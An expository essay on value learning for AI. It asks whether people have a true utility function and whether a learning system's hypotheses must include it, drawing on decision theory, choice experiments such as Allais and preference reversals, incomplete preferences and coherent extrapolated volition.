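# Is there a true human utility function, and must an AI's hypothesis space contain it?

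## Utility functions, hypothesis spaces and three separate questions

A common way of designing AI systems to pursue what people want assumes that a utility function describes human preferences. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. The system has to work out from evidence which function is the right one, and then act on it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski (2019) raised two doubts about this approach. He asked why anyone should think that a "true" utility function lies behind human preferences and why, if one does, it should be among the candidates the system can consider.

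Demski was replying to Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, who had claimed that a system can avoid the dangers of pursuing a slightly wrong goal by tracking its uncertainty about the goal. The two doubts also apply to a more general design. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post from a series on how AI systems might learn human values, describes a system that learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximises it, aiming to do better by people than they could do for themselves. The post adopts this model "by fiat" and adds that its defenders often appeal to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem from economics. How much the theorem supports the model depends on what the theorem assumes.

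### What the numbers mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains utility with a choice of holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers can represent that order if Cardiff gets the highest and Amsterdam the lowest. Economists call a utility function that represents only the order "ordinal".

Ranking outcomes from worst to best is not enough to choose between gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes the same, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

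To pin the numbers down, one has to ask the traveller about gambles. Suppose she would be equally happy with a certain trip to Bangkok and with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way up her scale. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. This is also the expected utility of the lottery, which is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability and added up:

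EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾

This richer kind of function is called "cardinal". Designs for value learning need cardinal functions because an AI system can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a cardinal utility function can describe. Their theorem is about preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and it assumes four axioms.

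- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person likes one better or likes both equally.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in her ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

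A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function, meaning that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof builds this function much as the holiday example did. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, every outcome in between matches some lottery between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the intermediate outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each prize in any lottery with its matching lottery. This reduces every lottery to one between the best and worst outcomes, and the person prefers whichever gives the larger chance of the best.

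The function is unique only up to its scale and its zero point. Giving Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 would describe the traveller's preferences equally well, with Bangkok at 4. If u describes her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, which one can report in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It therefore makes sense to ask how the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok compares with the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but not how much utility Bangkok has in itself.

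Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't establish whether anyone's do. Most philosophers who discuss the axioms treat them as standards of rationality, and even as standards they are disputed. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to rank a world in which two more people learn to read against one in which two more people live to sixty. If "preference" means only what someone would choose, completeness holds automatically, since she has to choose something, but if it means a judgement about which is better, she may not have made one. Someone whose preferences have gaps could fill them in several ways, each of which would yield a different utility function, and her present preferences would not determine which was the true one.

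A well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each trade from A to B to C and back to A, and end up with what she started with but less money. This gives people a reason to avoid circular preferences, but it isn't evidence that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as a long-standing observation that typical individuals do not conform to expected utility theory.

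Another disagreement concerns what a utility function is, even for someone who satisfies every axiom. Realists hold that it measures something in the person, such as how strongly she desires an outcome. Formalists hold that it is only a convenient way to write down her preferences. The meaning of "true" therefore depends on the view: for a realist, a system that learns the true function has learned a psychological fact, while for a formalist it has learned only a compact summary of how the person ranks gambles.

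### Learning from a fixed set of hypotheses

Demski's doubt about the candidates comes from the theory of learning. A Bayesian learner spreads its confidence over hypotheses and shifts it towards the ones that best predicted the evidence. The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses the learner can consider. The prior is how much confidence it has in each hypothesis before it sees any evidence, and the posterior is how much it has afterwards.

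Suppose a commuter starts a new job and wants to know how reliable her bus is. She considers two hypotheses, that the bus is late on 80 per cent of days and that it is late on 20 per cent. These make up her hypothesis space, and her prior gives each a probability of one half. On the first morning the bus is late, which is four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so her posterior is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. After a second late morning, it is about 0.94 and 0.06.

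Realizability is the assumption that one of the hypotheses in the space is true. When none of them is, the learner's model is misspecified. Suppose the bus is late on all 100 working days of the winter timetable and punctual on all 100 of the summer one. By the end of winter the commuter is almost certain that the bus is usually late. Each punctual summer morning divides the odds of "usually late" by four, but it takes 100 such mornings to undo the winter's evidence. After 98 of them she still gives "usually late" a weight of 94 per cent. At the end of summer she is back at one half, and the next year the cycle repeats. No amount of evidence will help her, because both of her hypotheses are false.

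The result would have been very different if she had included the hypothesis that the bus is late in winter and punctual in summer. Even with a prior weight of one in a million, this hypothesis would have been about 10,000 times as probable as "usually late" by the end of the first winter, because it predicted every late morning with certainty. Theorists say that a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth some weight, however small.

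A learner cannot consider every possible hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that, by a family of results known as no-free-lunch theorems, a learner has to start from a smaller set. Demski gives a simpler reason, that we and our machines are small parts of the world, and the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses we could write down. He also notes that without realizability, a Bayesian learner's beliefs may, like the commuter's, never settle. Nor does anything guarantee good calibration, meaning that what the learner holds with 90 per cent confidence turns out true about 90 per cent of the time.

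A system that learns what people want never observes their preferences, whereas the commuter can see whether the bus is late. The system infers preferences from choices, using a model of how preferences lead to choices, and that model may be wrong. Statisticians call a hidden quantity like this a latent variable. Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that misspecification is a worse problem than it first appears.

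Goodhart's law is the usual reason for doubting that a close utility function is good enough when the right one is missing. According to the law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

### Existence, containment and weight

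Demski's post in fact contains three questions, which discussions of value learning often run together:

1. Existence: is there a true utility function?
2. Containment: is it in the system's hypothesis space?
3. Weight: does it carry enough weight there to affect what the system does?

A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* gives a quick argument that a true human utility function exists. If every possible sequence of actions can be ranked, we can pick the best one and find a utility function for which it is optimal. Another commenter objected that the ranking would be full of hard judgement calls, and that "best" is no clearer than "true". The objection seems right as far as it goes. The argument does show that a function exists if the ranking does, but many functions put the same sequence at the top and rank everything below it differently. The ranking also assumes an answer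 to the hard question of what makes one sequence better than another.

A person can have a true utility function that is missing from an AI's hypothesis space. Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares about rent, travel time to work and quiet, and her preferences satisfy all four axioms. She then has a true utility function. The letting agency's program considers a hundred candidate functions, which trade rent against travel time at different rates, but none of them includes quiet. When she turns down a cheap, central flat above a bar, the program can only lower its estimate of how much she minds long journeys. Averaging the candidates doesn't help, because any average still depends only on rent and travel time. This is why Demski asks for an "explicit representation", meaning that the true function must be one of the candidates and not just resemble some of them.

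Now suppose the agency adds her true function to the list, so that containment holds. After some evidence, this function has a weight of 0.1 and the other candidates share the remaining 0.9. The program chooses the flat with the highest weighted average score. A flat above a nightclub scores 10 on every candidate except the true function, where it scores 0. A flat in a side street scores 8 on all of them. The averages are 9 and 8, so the program picks the flat above the nightclub. Demski first estimated that only a weight above one half guarantees the true function any consideration.

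The example also depends on the scale of the true function. A utility function has no natural scale, so the agency could multiply the true function by ten and still describe the woman's preferences correctly. The side-street flat would then score 80 on it, the averages would become 9 and 15.2, and the program would pick the side street, even though her preferences and the weight of 0.1 had not changed. A weight has no definite effect on decisions until someone puts the candidate functions on a common scale, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not supply one.

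If no true human utility function exists, the other two questions no longer have a clear basis. Demski wrote that it is then unclear how even to ask how well a system is doing. One commenter on his post thought that a system's hypothesis space need not contain the true function, as long as one of the system's models would veto whatever the person's actual preferences would veto.

All of this depends on what one means by "human". The flat-hunter is one person, but a system that acts on a large scale would need a function for everybody, and knowing each individual's true function is not enough to construct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines two travellers who share the same ranking of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, down to the same 3/4 lottery. One would love to go to Cardiff, while the other considers it the least bad of three poor options. Their preferences alone do not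 reveal whether it would be better to send the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok or the reverse, so adding their utilities together requires a further assumption about how the two scales compare. Even a single person's function may have to be tied to a particular time. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, several participants agreed that someone who hears one persuasive moral argument and never meets another could end up with different goals in life than if they had heard only the second.

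## Choice experiments: does one person have one utility function?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms predict how a person with a true utility function will choose, so choice experiments are direct evidence about whether people have one. People often make choices that contradict these predictions. Defenders of a single utility function reply that anyone whose preferences really violated the axioms would lose money, and that the observed violations are mistakes made by people whose underlying preferences are consistent.

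### Money pumps and noisy choosers

A money pump is a series of trades that loses money for someone with circular preferences. Suppose a collector prefers a portrait to her landscape, a still life to the portrait and the landscape to the still life, and will pay £1 for each exchange. Each time she makes all three exchanges with a dealer, she gets her landscape back and is £3 poorer. No utility function describes her preferences, because the landscape would need a higher utility than itself.

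*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits the philosopher Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive argument of this kind. He uses a money pump to defend completeness, then uses completeness to defend transitivity, continuity and independence.

A real collector might stop trading when she was offered the landscape again. Competition might also protect her, because rival dealers could offer the same swaps for 50p, then 10p, until the fee fell almost to nothing. The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv have argued that competitive markets eliminate traders who profit from money pumps. People could therefore have circular preferences all their lives without meeting anyone who exploited them.

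The other defence treats inconsistent choices as errors. A common model of error in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person picks an option c grows with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliably she picks the option with higher utility, and changing it does not change her utility function U. At β = 0 she picks at random. If two options are one unit of utility apart, she picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 95 per cent of the time when β is 3.

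We can test whether errors of this sort explain the data. Suppose people answer two questions that should reveal the same preference, and make errors equally often on each. Some will contradict themselves because they err only on the first question, and others because they err only on the second. These two kinds of contradiction should be equally common.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that he thought expected utility theory could not accommodate. In the first, a person can have either 100 million francs for certain or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, she can have either an 11 per cent chance of 100 million or a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10 per cent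 chance of 500 million in the second.

Let u(100) and u(500) be the utilities of the two prizes, and set the utility of nothing to 0, as the free choice of zero point allows. The two preferences then require:

- 100 million for certain: u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100), so 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500)
- a 10 per cent chance of 500 million: 0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100)

No utility function satisfies both, however cautious the person is about money, because caution only changes the sizes of u(100) and u(500). She has broken the independence axiom. In both questions she chooses whether to give up an 11 per cent chance of 100 million for a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. The only difference is that in the other 89 per cent of cases she gets 100 million in one question and nothing in the other, whatever she chooses.

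*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. In one of the largest, which John Conlisk ran with hypothetical prizes in the millions, about half of the 236 answers fitted expected utility theory, 44 per cent violated it in the way Allais described, and 7 per cent violated it in the opposite direction. Mistakes made equally often in both directions would not produce such a lopsided result.

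Yet Blavatskyy and colleagues call the paradox "fragile". It appears mostly with very large imaginary prizes. When Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller offered students small prizes, only 4 of 79 violated the theory with imaginary money and 6 of 74 with real money. Describing each lottery in stages also makes violations rarer. In Allais's gamble, nearly all the probability taken from the 100 million prize goes to the 500 million prize. When experimenters split it evenly between the top prize and nothing, most violations go in the opposite direction. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) found that results depended similarly on design in 14,909 observations of a related problem from Allais.

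These findings suggest that expected utility theory is a good approximation when the stakes are small. They give less support to the idea of one true utility function, because a person who had one would choose the same way however the experimenter described the lottery. The theory is also least accurate for very large prizes, at least when the prizes are hypothetical. This matters because a system that made major decisions for people would have to deal with large stakes.

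The broader findings about risky choice have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues repeated the experiments behind prospect theory with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this theory in 1979 as a better description of behaviour. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence was a set of 20 choices, which Ruggeri and colleagues group into 13 contrasts, and 12 of the 13 replicated. But the original payoffs were imaginary, so repeating the method cannot answer the objection about small real stakes.

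Allais did not think that people who chose as he predicted were making a mistake. Mongin (2017) takes up his phrase "the experimental definition of rationality" and proposes that experiments should help decide which theories are acceptable as standards of rational choice, as well as which describe behaviour. On this proposal, if careful people keep choosing as Allais predicted, that would count against the independence axiom as a standard of rationality.

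### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A more direct test is to ask about the same two bets in different ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. First, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If one utility function determined both answers, students would also set the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

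The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6 per cent of the time. A total of 127 students priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe bet.

Noise could still produce this pattern if the students had priced the bets carefully but chosen almost at random. But they had also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the choices of the safe bet that they later reversed had an average rating of 3.10, against 3.06 for those they did not reverse. To reduce carelessness, Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested 14 students one at a time, let them play the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, explained why an honest price was the best strategy, and asked each question three times with reminders of earlier answers. The students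 still priced the long shot higher in 56 per cent of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet, while the rate of reversals in the other direction was 11 per cent. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same inconsistency among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted, and were more common when the students' earnings depended on their answers. Collins and James (2015) add that Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996, in an experiment where people priced bets in auctions over several rounds. Practice may have helped people find out what they had preferred all along, or the auctions may have taught them a consistent way to name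 prices, and the drop in reversals fits both explanations.

Another of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, suggests why reversals happen. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the losses had no such effect on prices. Prices depended on how large the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's (0.55), but choices did not (−0.03). Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, whereas a choice between two bets has no natural starting point.

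Suppose one of the students would sell the safe bet for $3.90 and the long shot for $6. She should then prefer the long shot to $5 in cash, and $5 in cash to the safe bet. But she chose the safe bet over the long shot, so her preferences are circular, like the collector's. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003) offers the alternative explanation that the way of asking changes the preference. She would then rank the bets one way when she chooses and another way when she names prices. A system that learns from her answers would need some further reason to call either ranking the true one.

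### Looking for a preference underneath

Many behavioural economists accept this evidence and still look for a consistent preference beneath it. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to correct people's answers. An analyst estimates how much a person overweights small probabilities and how much more weight she gives to losses than to gains, removes both effects from her answers, and treats what is left as her utility function. The analyst then recommends the option that maximises its expected value.

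Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argued that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes, and that nobody has found such an agent. In their example, a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the display. He knows what both taste like and what they do to his health. Even with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, he might still want cake more when he saw it first. To call this a mistake, we would have to assume that his real preference ignores the order of the display, and whether he has such a preference is the question at issue.

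The critique seems to me strongest where a person has all the relevant facts and her choices still vary. But people can often tell whether they have made a mistake. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the Allais choices along with written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and few of those who had violated the axiom changed their minds. In 2022, by contrast, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then showed them where their choices had violated those axioms, and many revised their choices to fit. So some violations are errors by the chooser's own standards, but this doesn't show that all of them are, or that correcting the errors would leave a complete utility function. Proposals that define true preferences as what a person would want after reflection depend on how far such revision can go.

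In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank a person's options without assuming an underlying preference. On their definition, one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. The cafeteria customer has sometimes chosen cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so neither ranks above the other. If he never chooses a stale roll when either is available, both rank above the roll. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options, so their method still involves some judgements about error, though of a more limited kind.

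Their ranking can never run in a circle. Suppose the safe bet ranked above the long shot, the long shot above $5 in cash, and the cash above the safe bet. Someone offered all three could not take any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available. She has to take something, though, and if she takes the safe bet, the cash no longer ranks above it, because she chose the safe bet when the cash was available. The safe bet still ranks above the long shot, and the long shot above the cash. But neither the safe bet nor the cash ranks above the other, because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. The remaining ranking therefore has a gap and is not transitive.

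### Options that a person cannot rank

Preferences can also have gaps even when they never conflict. Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. The Lisbon employer then raises the salary by €500. She prefers the new Lisbon offer to the old one, but still does not prefer it to Oslo. If she had liked the original offers equally, she would now prefer Lisbon, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. So she did not like them equally, and her preferences did not rank them at all. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, describes preferences with this structure as common.

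One could object that she already has a preference but hasn't discovered it yet, and that another week's thought might show her that she wants to go to Oslo. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people's preferences really are incomplete.

Gaps seem to expose a person to a money pump. Suppose the woman holds the improved Lisbon offer. She agrees to swap it for Oslo, and then to swap Oslo for the original Lisbon offer, because she has no preference against either swap. She then pays €100 to get the €500 back. She now holds the offer she started with and has lost €100. Kaivanto reports that the philosopher Martin Peterson concluded from a case like this that no theory of rationality can be right if it permits a series of choices that the person knows in advance will end in a loss.

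Elliott Thornley replies that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the improved Lisbon offer, she refuses the original one, and the pump stops. Petersen later formalized the rule and argued that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from every such pump. The rule would also save the collector, but only if she refused the still life, which she prefers to the portrait she has. The woman with the job offers never has to refuse anything she prefers to what she has. So money pumps seem to me a weaker argument for completeness than for transitivity.

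Gustafsson would not accept the rule, because he holds that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen. Two women might both hold the Oslo offer and be able to swap it for the original Lisbon one, yet Thornley's rule could forbid one of them to swap only because she once held something better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule's success is a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle. Thornley himself argues only that advanced AI systems need not satisfy the axioms, and takes no position on whether rationality requires them.

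Kaivanto proposes another solution. Given only that the improved Lisbon offer beats the original, there are three ways to rank the three offers, and the improved Lisbon offer comes first in two of them. If each possible ranking gets a vote, she should keep the improved Lisbon offer and refuse Oslo. This stops the money pump, but it does so by filling the gap in her preferences, and it depends on giving every ranking an equal vote.

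### A set of functions that must agree

When completeness fails, one utility function can no longer describe a person's preferences exactly. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, showed in 1962 that there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to the lottery she prefers whenever she prefers one to another. But the function also ranks lotteries between which she has no preference.

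In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok obtained an exact description by using a set of functions. If a person's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that:

she likes p at least as much as q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every function U in the set

One utility function is enough to represent her preferences if they are complete. Otherwise, the functions in the set give conflicting rankings for exactly those pairs of lotteries that she cannot rank.

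Suppose two functions represent the preferences of the woman with the job offers, one giving more weight to her career and the other to her family. A job in Leeds has also become available.

| Offer | Career function | Family function |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 10 | 4 |
| Lisbon | 6 | 8 |
| Lisbon with €500 more | 7 | 9 |
| Leeds | 8 | 6 |

Both functions rank the improved Lisbon offer above the original, so she prefers it. They disagree about how Oslo compares with each Lisbon offer, so she has no preference between Oslo and either of them, as in the small-improvement argument. She also cannot rank Leeds against Oslo or the improved Lisbon offer. But suppose she could toss a coin between Oslo and the improved Lisbon offer. The toss has an expected utility of 8.5 on the career function and 6.5 on the family function, each higher than the figure for Leeds on the same function. She therefore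 prefers the toss to Leeds, although she does not prefer either of its prizes to Leeds.

A system that maximised a weighted average of the two functions would treat her differently. With equal weights, the improved Lisbon offer scores 8 and Oslo 7, so the system picks Lisbon. With 80 per cent of the weight on her career, Oslo scores 8.8 and Lisbon 7.4, so it picks Oslo. Her preferences don't determine the weights. As long as both functions have some weight, the system will never choose a job when she prefers another available one, but it will rank jobs that she has not ranked herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that steer people into particular careers on this basis.

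The theorem also implies that a hypothesis space would have to include sets of utility functions. If every hypothesis is a single function, none describes this woman correctly, even if the career function and the family function are both candidates. More than one set can describe her, since adding the average of the two functions would not change the preferences the set represents. The average favours whatever both functions favour. Even a set of functions cannot describe a person whose choices break transitivity, or the ranking of the safe bet, the long shot and the cash that Bernheim and Rangel's definition left.

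### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat gaps as only one reason to think that a utility function is at best an approximation. Systems that learn from behaviour often assume a reward function, which scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Keeping a promise is hard to score this way, because what someone should do now depends on what she said last week. A utility function over whole histories can handle promises, but it is so flexible that it can fit any behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function on which she likes apples more fits her purchases, but so does one that gives a score of 1 to exactly this sequence, which is no help in predicting what she will buy tomorrow.

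They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, and may do so differently in different contexts. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides, sometimes with an incomplete ranking. They prefer to explain mistakes by "resource rationality", in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention, rather than by the random errors of the Boltzmann model. A system would then infer how a person would act if she were more thoughtful and better informed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could raise their objection to the inner rational agent here too, since more thought need not produce a single consistent ranking.

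de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, agrees that a bare utility function leaves out the reasons for a preference, but is more optimistic about what lies behind it. He takes a person's values to be psychological facts and assigns a number to every outcome she cares about, including ones she has never considered. He is confident, for example, that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man. He infers it from more basic values such as health. This is good evidence that many preferences follow predictably from others. It is weaker evidence for a complete utility function, because nearly everyone's values agree about the scorpion, whereas the values of the woman choosing between Lisbon and Oslo pull in different directions.

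### Utility without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which a utility function assigns a number to every possible physical state of the universe and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

His example is a person who gets 10 units of utility if she ever presses a certain button and −10 if she never does. Each day, she is happy to wait until tomorrow. A program that reads through the history of the world can output 10 as soon as it finds a press. If she never presses the button, the program searches forever, because no finite stretch of history rules out a later press. No computable utility function therefore represents her preference, even though it is easy to state.

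Demski prefers an approach developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In it, a person attaches values to events she can think about, such as taking the job in Oslo, rather than to complete worlds. Her values only have to be consistent with each other and with her probabilities. If a picnic is worth 8 to her in dry weather and 0 in rain, and the chance of dry weather is 3/4, the picnic must be worth 6. In the button example, she needs only a probability that she will ever press the button, which she can lower each day that she doesn't. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and easier to believe that they have expectations of this kind.

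A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that it is awkward to define preferences over physical states, because our understanding of physics changes while we go on caring about the same things. But the reviewer thought Demski had not explained how to construct the events or how their values should change with new evidence, and doubted that anyone needs utility functions that a computer cannot calculate. The reviewer also mentioned infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that accounts for such changes and keeps the utility function.

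The students in the betting experiments are still inconsistent under Demski's approach, because their choices and prices conflict whether we attach values to worlds or to events. He grants that the expectations in human brains would not obey Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. At the end of the post he relaxes the requirement further, letting a person revise her expectations however she likes, provided nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets she is sure to lose. A system that learned her values on these terms would follow evaluations that change as she thinks, and there would be no fixed utility function for it to find.

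## Coherent extrapolated volition: defining true preferences by reflection

The people in the choice experiments had limited time, and many did not notice that their answers conflicted. Someone who believes in a true utility function can therefore disregard those answers and define the function by what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about them. This is the strongest reply to the evidence of inconsistent choices, because it allows people's current preferences to be inconsistent. The reply works only if careful thought would lead each person to one set of preferences.

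### A better-informed adviser

Philosophers call theories of this kind full-information accounts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". For example, a student would lose her desire to become a lawyer if it depended entirely on false beliefs about what lawyers do.

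In his 1986 version, Peter Railton asks what a person would want for her actual self if she were fully informed. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a guidebook, but she would want her ignorant self to buy one. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

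In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith added that the adviser's desires must form a coherent whole. He also expected all fully rational people to agree about what to do in any situation.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the general view "idealizing subjectivism". On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favour it after some process of idealization. The word "because" distinguishes this from the view that her idealized self merely detects what is valuable. Following the philosopher David Enoch, Carlsmith compares idealizing a person with finding an ideal judge of the time. We know what makes someone an ideal judge of the time because there is a correct time. An idealizing subjectivist has no such independent standard for choosing between ways of idealizing a person.

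### Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the first superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want after reflection. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, which he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was. The AI would model people in detail and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed further together.

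Yudkowsky names three problems that such a prediction can have. "Spread" is unpredictability, such as a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as if she would refuse the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her present self.

Where people's futures are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open until they decide. Where their wishes conflict, Yudkowsky thought a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have,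 but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. If humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of it. He still liked the rules about agreement as rules for a society, but he worried that building them into the AI from the start would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He now saw the extrapolation mainly as a way to ask people which AI, constitution or other arrangement they would want to replace that design with. Different starting designs might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and he was content with any final design that gave people a good place to live.

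Coherent extrapolated volition does not assume that humanity already has a utility function. Yudkowsky writes that "human psychology doesn't run on utility functions". The procedure might produce one, but he also planned for the case in which people's wishes never converge.

### Does reflection end in one place?

In 1988 the philosopher David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be presented in many ways. A patient deciding about an operation might read the survival statistics, study a diagram or watch a film of the surgery. All three can be accurate and vivid, yet each might leave her with a different desire. The choice experiments give this objection some support, since people chose differently when the same lottery was described in stages.

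The natural reply is to show her all three. This would work if the differences disappeared once she noticed them, but the order in which she saw them might still matter.

David Sobel (1994) argued that some information is available only to people who have lived a certain life. To compare growing up in an Amish community with growing up in a city, an adviser would have to know what it is like to live each life. But someone who has lived in the city can no longer experience Amish life as a person who has never known anything else. Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. She would still have to judge those lives from some standpoint, and full information does not determine which one she should take.

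One reply is that an adviser needs only the facts that bear on the decision. Lonnie's adviser needs to know some physiology but doesn't need the experience of a thousand lives. This reply is convincing for the glass of milk. It is less convincing for the woman choosing between jobs in Lisbon and Oslo, and much less so for an AI that shapes humanity's future, because those decisions depend on comparing whole ways of life.

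Connie Rosati (1995) questioned the adviser's authority, arguing that absorbing so much information would change a person's character, and that the original person may have no reason to care what the resulting stranger wants. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors instead of happy puppies, and cannot explain why in terms ordinary Joe would understand. Carlsmith doubts that anything settles whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

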